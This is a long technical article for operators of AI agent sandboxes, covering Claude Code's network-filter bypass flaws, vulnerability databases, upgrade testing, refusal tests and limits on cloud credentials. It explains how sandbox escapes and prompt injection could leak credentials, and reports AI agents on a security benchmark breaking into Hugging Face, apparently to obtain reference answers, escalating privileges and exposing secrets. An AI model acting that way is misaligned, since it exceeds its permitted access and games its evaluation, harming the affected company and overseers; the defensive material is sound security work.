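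| 24 November 2025 | sandbox-runtime 0.0.16 fixes the first flaw |
| 26 November 2025 | Claude Code 2.0.55 includes that fix |
| 4 December 2025 | CVE-2025-66479 becomes public, for the library only |
| 27 March 2026 | a fix for the second flaw appears in the library's public repository |
| 31 March 2026 | Claude Code 2.1.88 includes that fix, according to Anthropic |
| 3 April 2026 | Aonan Guan reports the second flaw to Anthropic |
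| 20 May 2026 | Guan publishes an account of it |

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the library did not properly enforce the network sandbox if the policy listed no allowed domains. An empty list was supposed to block all traffic, so the flaw affected users who had chosen the strictest setting. The filter still worked for those who allowed at least one domain.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives a low severity score of 1.8 to a flaw that let sandboxed code contact any server on the internet. An operator who ignored advisories scored below 4 would have missed it.

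Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, asked Anthropic to issue a CVE for Claude Code as well. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Anthropic refused because "the root cause is in the library". Lyons credits Guan with finding both flaws, but GitLab's advisory thanks a developer called bendrucker for reporting the first. Guan and bendrucker appear to have found it independently within a few days of each other.

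The convention of filing a flaw against the code that contains it is reasonable, and it works for developers who have added sandbox-runtime to a project and scan its dependencies. But most people affected had installed Claude Code, whose release notes described the fix as a change to how the proxy looks up addresses. Even a careful reader of those notes would not have known that the sandbox had been open.

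The second flaw affected allowlists with wildcards, such as an entry that permits all of one company's subdomains. The filter and the operating system could parse the same hostname differently, so the filter could approve it as a permitted name while the system connected to another server. Lyons reports Guan's warning that this flaw, combined with prompt injection, could be used to send out credentials, source code or anything else the sandbox could reach.

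Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its security team had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of an internal finding. Guan does not dispute the dates, but he objects that Anthropic published no CVE, advisory or release note. He told Lyons that a vendor can reasonably decide against a CVE but that an advisory "is a must".

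Anthropic told Lyons that the fix is a public commit and "anyone can view" it. This is weak notice, because few users read the commits of a library inside their tools, but an attacker looking for unannounced fixes might. The commit was public for four days before Claude Code included it, and for 54 days before Guan told users what it meant.

The flaws were in the network filter, and the limits on file access did not depend on it, so Guan goes too far in arguing that a sandbox with a hole is worse than none because its users believe they are protected. He is right about the missing notice, though, because upgrading does not recover a key that has already leaked; it only stops further leaks. Guan advises anyone who used a wildcard allowlist on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period as a possible leak, but users will only know to check their logs and replace their keys if somebody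 tells them.

Guan and Anthropic also disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Guan says 2.1.90 and Anthropic says 2.1.88, so 2.1.90 is the safer minimum. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* shows that a national response team may warn users about a flaw that has no CVE, although this warning repeated what was already public. When a vendor fixes flaws silently, the operator needs to follow the release feeds of both the tool and its sandbox library, and to set the maximum pin age that also catches gVisor's early fixes.

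### The official lists in late 2026

The NVD used to add its own analysis to every CVE, including a severity score and a list of affected products, which many scanners use to match flaws to software. Since 15 April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, has analysed only some CVEs. NIST (2026) attributes the change to a 263 per cent rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

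Management problems also contributed to the backlog. A US inspector general found that NIST had let a contract for the analysts lapse in February 2024 after two years' notice, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had put much of its effort into scoring flaws, although nearly 80 per cent of submissions already came with a score.

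NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the categories of critical software, which include operating systems, hypervisors and container environments. Firecracker, runc and the Linux kernel should therefore qualify. A library qualifies only when critical software contains it and needs it to work, so a JavaScript sandbox such as enclave-vm may not.

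Other flaws still get an entry, marked as lowest priority, and anyone can email NIST to ask for one to be analysed. Backlog entries dated before 1 March 2026 also have no scheduled analysis. An unanalysed entry may contain a description and the submitter's score but no product list from NIST. A scanner that relies on that list may report nothing, just as it would for a component without flaws.

The other important US list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, in which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) records flaws that attackers have used. On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the order that had established the catalogue with BOD 26-04, which binds federal civilian agencies. The new order kept the catalogue and made a flaw's listing there one of four criteria for deciding how quickly to fix it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize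 Vulnerability Patching by Risk* lists the other three: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker gains.

A KEV entry is a strong reason to act, but the absence of one offers little reassurance, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack. Attacks on a sandbox engine that few organisations run could go unnoticed for a long time. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that the order's guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

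### Whether AI has increased the number of advisories

AI tools have very probably increased the number of published flaws, but nobody has measured how much of the increase they caused. In June 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams raised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 CVEs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of the increase to AI systems that search for flaws. Mozilla, for example, used two Anthropic models to find and fix 271 bugs for a single Firefox release.

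Some of the growth comes from old flaws that never had an entry, which GitHub and VulnCheck have been cataloguing. There is also more software every year, and some open-source projects are getting their first serious security review.

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November, about 50% more than the association had forecast for the whole year.

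The forecasters also found that the share of flaws needing urgent action had stayed small and steady, and they expected the work of patching live systems not to grow. But if the share is steady, the number of urgent flaws rises with the total, which is now well above their forecast. Sandbox operators may notice the increase less, because they follow perhaps a dozen components, and the larger change for them may be in speed. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the security company Sysdig, told ITPro in *'The economics of vulnerability discovery have changed'* that a detailed advisory also gives attackers material that AI can turn into an exploit.

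### Deciding whether a flaw is reachable

An advisory describes a flaw in a product, and the operator has to decide what it means for one installation, starting with whether the flawed code runs there. For CVE-2025-66479 this takes a minute, because it depends only on whether the allowlist was empty. The November runc flaws take longer to assess, because the operator has to find out where every image comes from and whether the service ever builds one from a downloaded project.

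The operator then has to check whether an attacker needs access to the guest or the host. Many advisories describe flaws that only someone who can already run code on the machine can exploit. If that machine is the guest, code inside an agent's sandbox already meets the requirement. If it is the host, as with the flaw in Firecracker's jailer, the attacker must first escape the sandbox or get into the host another way.

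If the advisory is too vague to settle either point, treating the flaw as reachable is safer, because a mistake would only mean one unnecessary upgrade.

CISA's criteria need some adapting for sandboxes. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) explains that CISA designed the order for the edge of a network and gives less urgency to flaws further inside, because intruders there mostly use stolen passwords and poor configuration. An agent sandbox often sits well inside the network and has no public address. Yet an agent that reads web pages or other people's repositories takes instructions from outside, so the operator should count its sandbox as exposed. An attacker can also automate the delivery by planting the same text in many repositories. A flaw that allows a reliable escape to the host gives the attacker full control. It therefore meets three of the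 four criteria before anyone has reported an attack.

Two numerical estimates can help with the fourth. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and LEV, which NIST has proposed, estimates the probability that they already have. Both are likely to be less informative for niche software, where few attacks become known, so they are better for raising a flaw's priority than for lowering it.

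### Setting a deadline and recording the decision

CISA's shortest patching deadline is three days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gives the example of a flaw that meets all four criteria, in which case agencies must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three criteria are enough for the three-day deadline. The lower threshold is more sensible for a sandbox, because evidence of an attack is the criterion most likely to be missing.

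A three-day deadline is demanding. A Verizon report cited by CyberScoop found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who formerly ran CISA's KEV section, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new limits, but CISA is already setting such deadlines for individual flaws. Ferris (2026), in *CISA*, reports that CISA added two flaws to the catalogue on 23 October and told agencies to fix them by 26 October.

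The short deadline works only if few flaws receive it. At one agency that CISA examined, 1 per cent of flaws needed a fix within three days and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. A sandbox operator can do the same, fixing a reachable flaw within three days if it lets code escape the sandbox or bypass the network filter, and leaving unreachable flaws until the next scheduled upgrade. Flaws in between, such as those that reveal host information, might get two weeks, close to the previous average for federal agencies.

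If there is no fix, the deadline should apply to the workaround. The operator should also look for signs of an earlier attack, because installing a new version does not remove an intruder.

The following table shows how an imaginary operator might record four decisions.

| Component | Flaw | Reachable here? | Decision | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.50 | CVE-2025-66479, filed against sandbox-runtime | yes, the allowlist is empty | install 2.0.55 or later within three days, then check logs and replace keys | the logs show unexpected connections |
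| Firecracker 1.14.1 | CVE-2026-5747 | assume so: agents have root in the guest, and the service uses snapshots | install 1.14.4 within three days | somebody restores an older engine |
| runc 1.3.2 | CVE-2025-31133 | no, the service runs only images that the operator builds from trusted code | move to 1.3.3 or later at the next scheduled upgrade | the service starts building images from downloaded projects |
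| Terrarium | CVE-2026-5752 | yes, it runs code written by the agent | no fix exists, so put it inside a microVM within three days and plan a replacement | the replacement is late |

The last column matters most for flaws that the operator has decided to leave for a while. The decision to leave the runc flaw is sound only while the service runs only its own images. A developer who later adds a feature for building downloaded projects may never have heard of CVE-2025-31133. Unless the record is somewhere they will see it, they will not know that the feature exposes the service to a published escape.

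## Testing an upgrade before it replaces the pinned version

A three-day deadline leaves little time to test a patched version. But skipping the test is risky, because an upgrade can stop workloads, weaken a protection, or fail to close the flaw it was meant to fix.

### How an upgrade can do harm

The runc release of November 2025 closed three container escapes, but it also stopped Docker from starting containers for people who ran it inside an LXC container. The same question about the failure appeared on two forums under the title *Can not run docker in ubuntu22.04 container*. In one thread, a maintainer of Incus, a manager for LXC containers, traced the failure to the security fix. In the other, on Ubuntu's forum, a reply explained that the fix had exposed a limitation in AppArmor.

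According to RDR-IT's *Docker*, the error appeared when the containerd.io package went from version 1.7.28-1 to 1.7.28-2. The package also contains runc, so the update was more significant than the minor repackaging it looked like.

The fixes caused other failures on busy machines. The new path lookup code detects when another process renames or mounts something at the same moment. After 32 retries, it stopped with a message about a possible attack, although the machine was only under heavy load. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3 per cent and added a patch before the public release. Some vendors had already received a pre-release version without that patch, so anyone who tested a vendor's early build tested different code from the public release.

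More faults were found after the release. The notes for runc 1.3.4 list a mistake in how the fixes set permissions on temporary in-memory folders. Red Hat recorded that customers hit the regressions in builds that had only the security patches, and named 1.2.9, 1.3.4 and 1.4.0 as the versions that fix both the security flaws and the regressions. Ubuntu issued its own correction on 24 November, 19 days after runc's release.

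That notice, Ubuntu's *runc-app, runc-stable regression* (2025), lists a corrected runc package for Ubuntu 24.04 that a standard system update installs. It seems to conflict with Andronchik and Lokhmakov's finding that only the snap received the fixes there. They may have mistaken the runc-app source package for a snap. An operator on Ubuntu should check which version of runc is installed.

An upgrade can also change a security default without breaking anything. gVisor's switch to directfs in 2023 made the sandbox rely more on Linux's own filesystem isolation, but a test of ordinary workloads would have shown only faster file access.

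An incomplete fix is harder to notice, because the new version is listed as fixed. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors. CVE-2024-0132, a race condition in the toolkit with a severity score of 9.0, let a malicious container image reach the host's files. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-0132)* gives 1.16.2 as the fixed version. But Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that a similar race condition remained and versions up to 1.17.3 were vulnerable in their default configuration. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, announced the bypass in February, about five months after the original fix, and operators who had upgraded promptly in September had been exposed throughout that time.

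Upgrades sometimes introduce a flaw, as Firecracker 1.13.0 apparently did with CVE-2026-5747, or bring back an old one. NVD's *CVE-2023-27561* describes a runc flaw that exists because a later change undid the fix for CVE-2019-19921. The entry lists the affected versions only as "through 1.1.4", which suggests that every older version is affected too, but GitLab's *CVE-2023-27561* (2023) starts the range at 1.0.0-rc95. An operator who had the earlier fix and then upgraded to that release became vulnerable again, and stayed so until version 1.1.5, which Cascella's *CVE-2023-27561 runc* (2023) lists as the fix.

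### Building the test and running ordinary work

The test should use the same pinned image digest, guest kernel and settings as production, and change only the component under test. If the base image changes at the same time, nobody can tell which change caused a failure. For the same reason, Andronchik and Lokhmakov held constant the host's kernel, its Linux distribution and the version of each product's programming library.

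Some components, however, have to be upgraded together. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for toolkit version 1.17.8 describe failures that occurred when an older toolkit ran with a newer version of its command-line component. The operator should therefore test the exact combination that will go into production and then deploy those same files, because rebuilding them could introduce untested changes.

The next step is to run ordinary jobs, including unusual ones such as building images or running Docker inside the sandbox. A single successful run says little about an occasional fault. If each start has an independent 3 per cent chance of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* starts is

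1 − 0.97ⁿ

Ten starts would reveal the fault only about 26 per cent of the time, and 99 starts would be needed to raise that to 95 per cent. As a rough rule, if *n* starts produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. Sarai ran more than 50,000 starts after correcting the retry problem and saw no failures, which suggests a rate below about 0.006 per cent under those conditions.

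The test conditions matter as much as the number of starts. The runc fault occurred only when many renames and mounts happened at once, so 50,000 starts on an idle machine could have failed to trigger it. Some vendors ran the corrected version under heavy load for three to four days before reporting that the failures had effectively stopped.

### Refusal tests

A workload test checks that permitted actions still succeed. A refusal test, which needs no exploit, attempts a forbidden action from inside the sandbox, and the upgrade passes only if the attempt fails.

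| Forbidden action | What the test attempts | What could make a pass meaningless |
|---|---|---|
| reading a host path | opening a marker file placed on the host, outside every shared folder | the file is missing, or only root in the guest could see it |
| reaching the cloud metadata address, where programs can obtain the machine's credentials | sending it a request | the test machine is not in the cloud, so nothing answers |
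| resolving an outside name | looking up a public website's address | the test network has no working name server |
| gaining privileges | becoming root, or using a privilege that the settings withhold | the privileged program that the test relies on is not installed |

The last column shows why the test needs a control. The operator runs the same test in a deliberately open sandbox, where the action should succeed. If the action fails there too, the operator can't conclude anything about the boundary from the test. The open sandbox should hold no real data or credentials, because it lacks the usual protection.

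Andronchik and Lokhmakov handled a similar problem by recording some results as inconclusive, neither a pass nor a failure. One of their checks compared the privileges of code in the sandbox with those of the test program on the host. In microsandbox and Arrakis, the code and the test program both ran as root, so their privileges matched. The match did not show a leak, and a test that allowed only "pass" and "fail" would have had to give a wrong answer.

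A test's result also depends on the account that runs it. Claude Cowork's shared disk was visible only to root inside the virtual machine, so a test run from the agent's own account would not have shown that the host's files were exposed. For a microVM, the operator should repeat the tests as root, because an attacker who exploits the guest kernel will have root access.

Tests also need to run under the production policy. Claude Code's first network flaw appeared only when the allowlist was empty, so a test with even one permitted domain would have missed it. An operator who uses several policies should run the refusal tests under each one, including the strictest, which people may assume needs no testing.

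### Reading back the settings in force

A refusal test covers only the actions it tries, so the operator should also compare the settings in force before and after the upgrade. For a sandbox process, these include its system-call filter, privileges, AppArmor or SELinux label, and mounted folders. The service that controls the sandboxes needs the same check. containerd sets the permissions on its control socket each time it starts, and the socket's protection then depends on which group owns it. Its maintainers also recommend watching the log for deprecation warnings, which can reveal settings that a future upgrade will no longer support.

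The operator has to read these settings from the running processes, because a configuration file shows only the requested values. gVisor, for example, discards any AppArmor profile requested through Docker and reports no error, so the configuration still names a profile that isn't in effect. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, the operator cannot restore the profile without changing gVisor's source code.

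Even a check of a running process can give the wrong result if it doesn't cover every thread. Linux applies system-call filters to individual threads, the parts of a program that run in parallel. Cloud Hypervisor's leading thread processes the startup options, and the program then puts filters on the threads that do the work. In earlier runs of their study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov read only the leading thread, found no filter, and concluded that Cloud Hypervisor ran without one. When they read all the threads, 32 of 33 had a filter.

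This mistake made Cloud Hypervisor look less secure than it was. The same mistake could hide a serious weakness in an engine that has a filter on its main thread but not on its other threads. If an upgrade only changed when the filter is applied, the operator could also think a protection had been lost and reject a needed fix.

A check can make a sandbox look safer than it is, as happened with Daytona. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the process that sets up Daytona's containers had none of root's special privileges, so the check passed. But Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which would give those privileges back to the next program that runs. The check has to examine the process that runs the agent's code, after that code has started.

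Two runs can differ for reasons other than the upgrade. One check compared the list of disk partitions in a Daytona container with the host's. It reported no leak in one run and a leak in the next, because an earlier sandbox had left a disk attached to the host before the first run. Repeating each test on the old version shows how much its results vary without the upgrade.

### Why a clean result does not show that no flaw exists

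Tests for known flaws are good at catching the return of an old flaw. A permanent test for CVE-2019-19921 could have detected the regression in runc before release, and maintainers are in a better position than operators to keep such tests. These tests are much less effective against variations of a flaw. A test that repeated the original attack with a fake procfs file would have missed CVE-2025-52881, which used a real procfs file in the wrong place.

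Trend Micro found the gap in NVIDIA's fix by reviewing the patch, and it advises operators to validate every patch after applying it. This is sound advice for checking settings and testing known attacks, but few operators can analyse a race condition themselves. Trend Micro also sells products that detect this attack, so it benefits from doubts about patches. Still, the incomplete fix shows that operators should watch for follow-up advisories after installing a patch.

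Running more tests does not solve this problem. The 3/*n* estimate applies to faults that occur by chance in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tested. Fifty thousand clean starts therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a malicious image could escape. All the refusal tests above could pass on a version of Firecracker with CVE-2026-5747, because none of them attacks the virtual devices.

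Andronchik and Lokhmakov add that many exploit tests would pass for trivial reasons. If they had run five known exploits against the three kinds of engine they compared, most attempts would have failed because the exploit targeted a different design. A long list of passes can therefore make testing look much more thorough than it was.

### Moving a small share of work first

Once these tests pass, the operator can send a small share of real work to the new version. It is best to start with jobs that have no credentials, no private data and little network access, which limits the damage a bad release can do. These jobs should run on separate hosts because, if the new version has an escape flaw, an attacker could use one of them to reach more sensitive jobs on the same host.

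The share of sandboxes sent to the new version determines which faults the operator will see. Suppose a service starts 10,000 sandboxes a day and sends 2 per cent of them, or 200, to the new version. A fault that affects 3 per cent of starts would appear about six times on the first day. A fault that affects one start in 10,000 would take 50 days on average to appear, and looking for so rare a fault would not justify delaying a security fix that long.

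Low-privilege jobs also differ from the rest of the workload because they may never build an image or start a nested container, the operations where runc's update caused trouble. The operator should therefore increase the share of jobs on the new version in steps, and include every remaining type of job before the last step. The operator should move the pin for all jobs only after that, and to the same digest that passed the tests.

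### The emergency path

If the pinned version has a critical flaw that an attacker can reach, operators should shorten the testing, and they can skip the long load test and the slow increase in traffic. They should still run the refusal tests and check the settings, because these steps can run automatically in minutes and can catch a change that would leave the sandbox open. Running a few dozen ordinary jobs will show whether the new version fails outright.

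While testing the fix, the operator can suspend the workloads that the flaw endangers most. For the runc flaws of November 2025, those were jobs that involved untrusted images, and the rest could have kept running.

In an emergency, the suspended jobs should move first, rather than the least sensitive ones as in a routine upgrade. They can restart as soon as the new version has passed the short test. If it breaks some of them, they are no worse off than they were while suspended, and the operator learns about the fault without disrupting other jobs.

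The hardest decision comes when the fixed version breaks something important. Many Docker users went back to the old package in November 2025. RDR-IT told its readers to downgrade. A user in the Incus thread suggested an older version of runc and was told that this "re-introduces the security issues fixed in the newer version". c11umw (2025), a user on Docker's forum, held the package at its old version so other updates could continue, but acknowledged this was not ideal.

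A sensible rule is never to return to a version with a known escape unless something else contains the escape. For these runc flaws, that could be a virtual machine around the whole container host, or a user namespace that covers runc as well as its containers. Some people who ran Docker inside LXC may already have had such a user namespace, which made a downgrade less dangerous for them than for someone running Docker directly on a server. Another workaround turned off AppArmor for the outer container, which let people keep the fixed runc but removed a layer of protection from everything else in that container.

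The exception should cover only the jobs that fail, and it should have an end date. According to RDR-IT, a new version of Proxmox, the virtualization platform many of these users ran, appeared to have fixed the problem by 26 November. A package hold stays in place until someone removes it, so anyone who forgot theirs would still have been running the flawed runc months later.

Some rollbacks do not change the version number. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for toolkit version 1.17.4 state that it no longer mounts certain compatibility libraries from the container by default, but that a setting restores the old behaviour. Trend Micro reports that 1.17.4 is vulnerable when that setting is on. An operator who turned it on to repair a broken job would have reopened the flaw, while a scanner that checked only versions would have reported the machine as fixed. Version 1.17.5 restored support for the feature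 through a separate mechanism, according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.17.5*, so upgrading again was a better remedy.

### Snapshots and saved sessions

Changing the pinned version normally affects only sandboxes that start afterwards. A running microVM keeps its old monitor until it stops, and a running gVisor sandbox keeps its old Sentry. A service whose sessions last for days therefore needs a limit on session length, or the exposure window stays open until the longest session ends.

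A snapshot can preserve an old component even longer, because it records the guest's memory, including the running guest kernel. Restoring the snapshot with a patched monitor removes the monitor's flaw, but the old guest kernel resumes with all its flaws. If an attacker had taken over the guest before the snapshot, their program resumes too.

The test therefore has to cover restored sandboxes as well as new ones. The operator should restore a snapshot from the old version on the new one, then repeat the refusal tests inside it. The new version also has to save and restore its own sessions correctly. Faults are common in this process, and E2B made one of its two Firecracker builds in May 2026 to fix one.

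Saved sessions also make it harder to roll back an upgrade, because an older engine may be unable to read a snapshot made by a newer one. Users could then lose whatever they had saved since the upgrade. The operator can find out whether a rollback is possible by testing this in advance. Keeping both engine versions installed avoids the loss, but if the older one has an escape flaw, every session that still uses it needs the same extra isolation as after any other rollback.

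A safer way to keep a user's work is to save the files and discard the memory. The service replaces the old sandbox with a new one started from the current image, then copies the project into it. This replaces the guest kernel and ends any program an attacker left running, but the user loses open programs and unsaved state. Any malicious files in the project are copied too, so the service must still treat the project as untrusted.

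## Limiting the cloud identity that a sandbox can reach

An operator cannot patch a flaw that nobody has published, so an escape remains possible after every upgrade and test. How much an attacker gains by escaping onto a cloud machine depends largely on the machine's workload identity, the account its programs act under. Most cloud machines have one so that programs can fetch files or write logs without a stored password. A role lists the account's permissions.

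### From the host to the cloud account

A program gets credentials for its machine's role from the provider's metadata service, which each machine can reach at a fixed local address. The service returns a temporary key, which the program uses to sign requests to the provider's other services. After an escape, the attacker's code can do the same. The metadata service can't distinguish that code from the operator's software, since both run on the same machine, and the other services check only whether the role permits the request. If the role can read all of a company's storage, a single escape lets the attacker read all of it.

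In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a security benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the reference answers. Docker's *17,600 Actions* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the agents ran code through a template engine, accessed cloud metadata, and gained higher privileges within a Kubernetes cluster. They also exposed a production secret containing 136 keys and used a stolen credential to enter the corporate network. The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's own software, not by escaping from a sandbox there, but an attacker who had escaped from one could continue in the same way.

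### Session tokens and hop limits

Amazon's metadata service originally answered any simple web request. This helped attackers who could not run code on a machine but could trick one of its web programs into fetching an address of their choice. The newer version requires a program to obtain a session token with a different type of request, then include the token in a header on every later request. A tricked program usually cannot change the type of request or add a header, so the attack fails. Code in a sandbox can do both, so session tokens alone do not stop it.

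A hop limit can stop a container from getting a session token. Every network packet carries a counter, and each router that forwards the packet reduces the counter by one and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. With a hop limit of 1, the reply containing the token starts with a counter of 1, which is enough to reach the host. A container normally has its own private network, with the host acting as its router. The host would have to reduce the counter to zero to forward the reply to the container, so it discards the reply.

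This protection works only if the operator switches off the older version of the service, which needs no token. It also fails for a container that shares the host's network, which receives the reply because the host doesn't have to forward it. Operators sometimes raise the limit to 2 because one program in a container needs the credentials, but this can make the credentials available to the other containers on the machine.

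A hop limit cannot stop code that already controls the host, because the metadata service's reply reaches the host without being forwarded. A firewall rule on the host cannot stop it either, because an attacker with root can remove the rule.

Blocking the metadata address still helps against code that has not escaped the sandbox. *This Shit is Hard* (Moore) describes the microVMs that the software company Chainguard uses for builds and agents. Their network layer always blocks cloud metadata, even when a team has relaxed the other rules. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that refuses metadata addresses even if they are on the allowlist. Its proxy looks up each hostname once, checks the resulting address and connects to that same address, so an attacker cannot pass the check with a harmless address and then point the hostname to the metadata service.

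### A role with one readable path

Nothing on the host can reliably keep the machine's credentials from an attacker who controls the host, so the role has to grant only the permissions the machine needs. If the machine needs no access to cloud services, the operator can leave it without a role, so that the metadata service has no credentials to give out.

Most sandbox machines need to download images and send logs. Permission to add log entries should not include permission to delete them, or a thief could erase the evidence. Even read access to images carries some risk, because a thief who can download all of a company's images may find a more powerful key in one of them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 300,000 images that found secrets in 8.5 per cent of them.

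Suppose the machine also has to fetch reports for its agents to summarise. On Amazon's cloud, the policy for that task could be:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/input/*"
  }]
}
```

The policy permits only reading files under one path in one storage bucket. The following table shows what a thief could do with stolen credentials for a role that had only this policy.

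| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| read a report under `input/` by its exact name | succeeds |
| list the reports | fails, because listing needs a separate permission |
| change or delete a report | fails |
| read another path or bucket | fails, unless that bucket's own policy admits the role |
| start machines, create accounts or read stored secrets | fails |
| use the credentials from a computer elsewhere | succeeds until they expire, unless the operator has restricted where they work |

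The ban on listing gives limited protection, because an attacker on the host can see the report names that current jobs use and could guess others. Names often follow a pattern, such as a customer number and a date. If `input/` holds every customer's reports, the attacker could read many of them. A separate path for each customer would be safer, but each job would then need its own credentials.

Credential expiry also gives little protection while the attacker controls the host, because their code can request new credentials whenever the old ones expire. To end the theft, the operator has to shut the machine down and revoke the credentials already issued to it.

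### Separate identities for separate tasks

Kubernetes has its own accounts, called service accounts. By default, it places a token for one of them in every pod, a group of containers started together. Code in the pod can read the token as an ordinary file, without escaping its container, and use it to send requests to the cluster's control interface. The account's permissions determine what those requests can do.

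Podala Narasimha recommends switching this off for every pod that does not need the control interface, especially code-execution sandboxes. Chainguard applies the same rule to the pods that host its microVMs. According to Moore, these pods contain no service-account tokens or mounted secrets, so an attacker who escaped from the virtual machine into the pod would find none.

Some agents need access to the cluster. Podala Narasimha gives each agent and each class of tool server its own service account, with read-only permissions by default. These permissions exclude reading secrets, issuing tokens for other accounts, running commands in other pods and changing permissions, since an agent could use any of these to gain more privileges. A separate rule at the control interface prevents agents from deleting workloads, and an attacker with a stolen token cannot avoid it by contacting the interface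 directly. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the framework works, but the reasoning behind these restrictions does not depend on how the agent behaves.

Separate accounts offer less protection when tasks share a machine, because an attacker who controls the host can read the tokens of every pod on it. For example, an attacker who escapes from the sandbox of an agent that summarises reports can take the token of an agent that deploys software from the same machine. The operator therefore has to run tasks with very different permissions on different machines.

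An employee could also ask a shared agent to do something that the agent has permission to do but the employee does not. Podala Narasimha proposes that a gateway exchange the employee's token for a narrower one that names both the employee and the agent. Each tool then permits only what both the employee and the agent are allowed to do.

### Tokens that expire and work in one place

An audience-bound token names the service that should accept it, and other services should reject it. If an agent sends such a token to a malicious tool server, the server's owner can't use it to log in to the cluster. The large cloud providers use the same idea to avoid permanent keys. The cluster issues a short-lived token meant only for the provider's login service, which exchanges it for temporary credentials for one role. Chainguard goes further and creates a token at the moment a workload reads it.

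The benefit of a short credential lifetime depends on how quickly thieves act. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys, without advertising them. Help Net Security reports that in the first round, with 100 images on Docker Hub, the Amazon keys were used after a median of 51 seconds, and all of them had been tried within 15 minutes.

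A token that lasts 15 minutes has 7.5 minutes left on average if someone steals it at a random moment. That is nearly nine times the median delay in the experiment, so expiry would not have kept most of these thieves out, but it would have limited what they could do afterwards. Many of the first uses only tested whether the key worked, and about half of the IP addresses that contacted Amazon were used for nothing else.

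The decoy AI keys show a clearer benefit of short-lived credentials. Thieves tested the OpenAI keys soon after publication and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last image went up, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied the account. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that the first thieves had sold the keys, in which case a credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to the buyer.

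Narrow permissions also seem to have helped. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those to run a model. But this evidence is about bots that collect keys in bulk and can move on to the next one, and someone attacking a particular company may still want a key that reads only one folder.

### A separate cloud account for sandbox machines

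Running the sandbox in a separate cloud account limits the damage from a mistake in a role's permissions. An account is the provider's unit for holding a customer's machines, storage and permissions, and a company can have many. A role in one account normally has no access to another unless the other account's administrator grants it. If someone accidentally lets the sandbox machines read all storage, an escape exposes only the storage in the sandbox account, which should hold just the inputs and results of jobs.

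The separation fails if the production account trusts the sandbox account. Operators may want this trust so that jobs can write results directly to a production database, but it is safer for a production service to collect the results, because then no sandbox credential gives access to production. That service still has to treat the results as untrusted, since an attacker may have written them.

Separate accounts add administrative work, because the operator must maintain permissions and copy images in more than one place. The extra work seems worthwhile for a service that runs strangers' code or feeds its agents text from the web. A small team whose sandboxes hold nothing valuable may get most of the benefit from a minimal role alone.

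### How a credential broker works

Cloud roles do not cover everything an agent needs, such as a key for a model provider or for GitHub. For these keys the operator can use a credential broker, which in Ghosh's Tracekit Box works as follows:

1. The operator stores the real key on the host and binds it to exact hostnames and to one header.
2. The virtual machine receives a placeholder instead of the key.
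3. A program in the virtual machine sends a request with the placeholder in that header.
4. A proxy on the host checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request.
5. The proxy removes the key from the response if it appears there.

If the proxy finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, it blocks the request. Otherwise, a service might repeat part of the request in an error message and deliver the key to the sandbox.

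The proxy has to decrypt a request to change its header. According to Anthropic, the operator must therefore install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there trust it. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. The operator can instead give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. For Git, the agent would send a command to the tool, and a service on the host would add the password before contacting the repository. This avoids decryption, but the operator needs a tool for each service.

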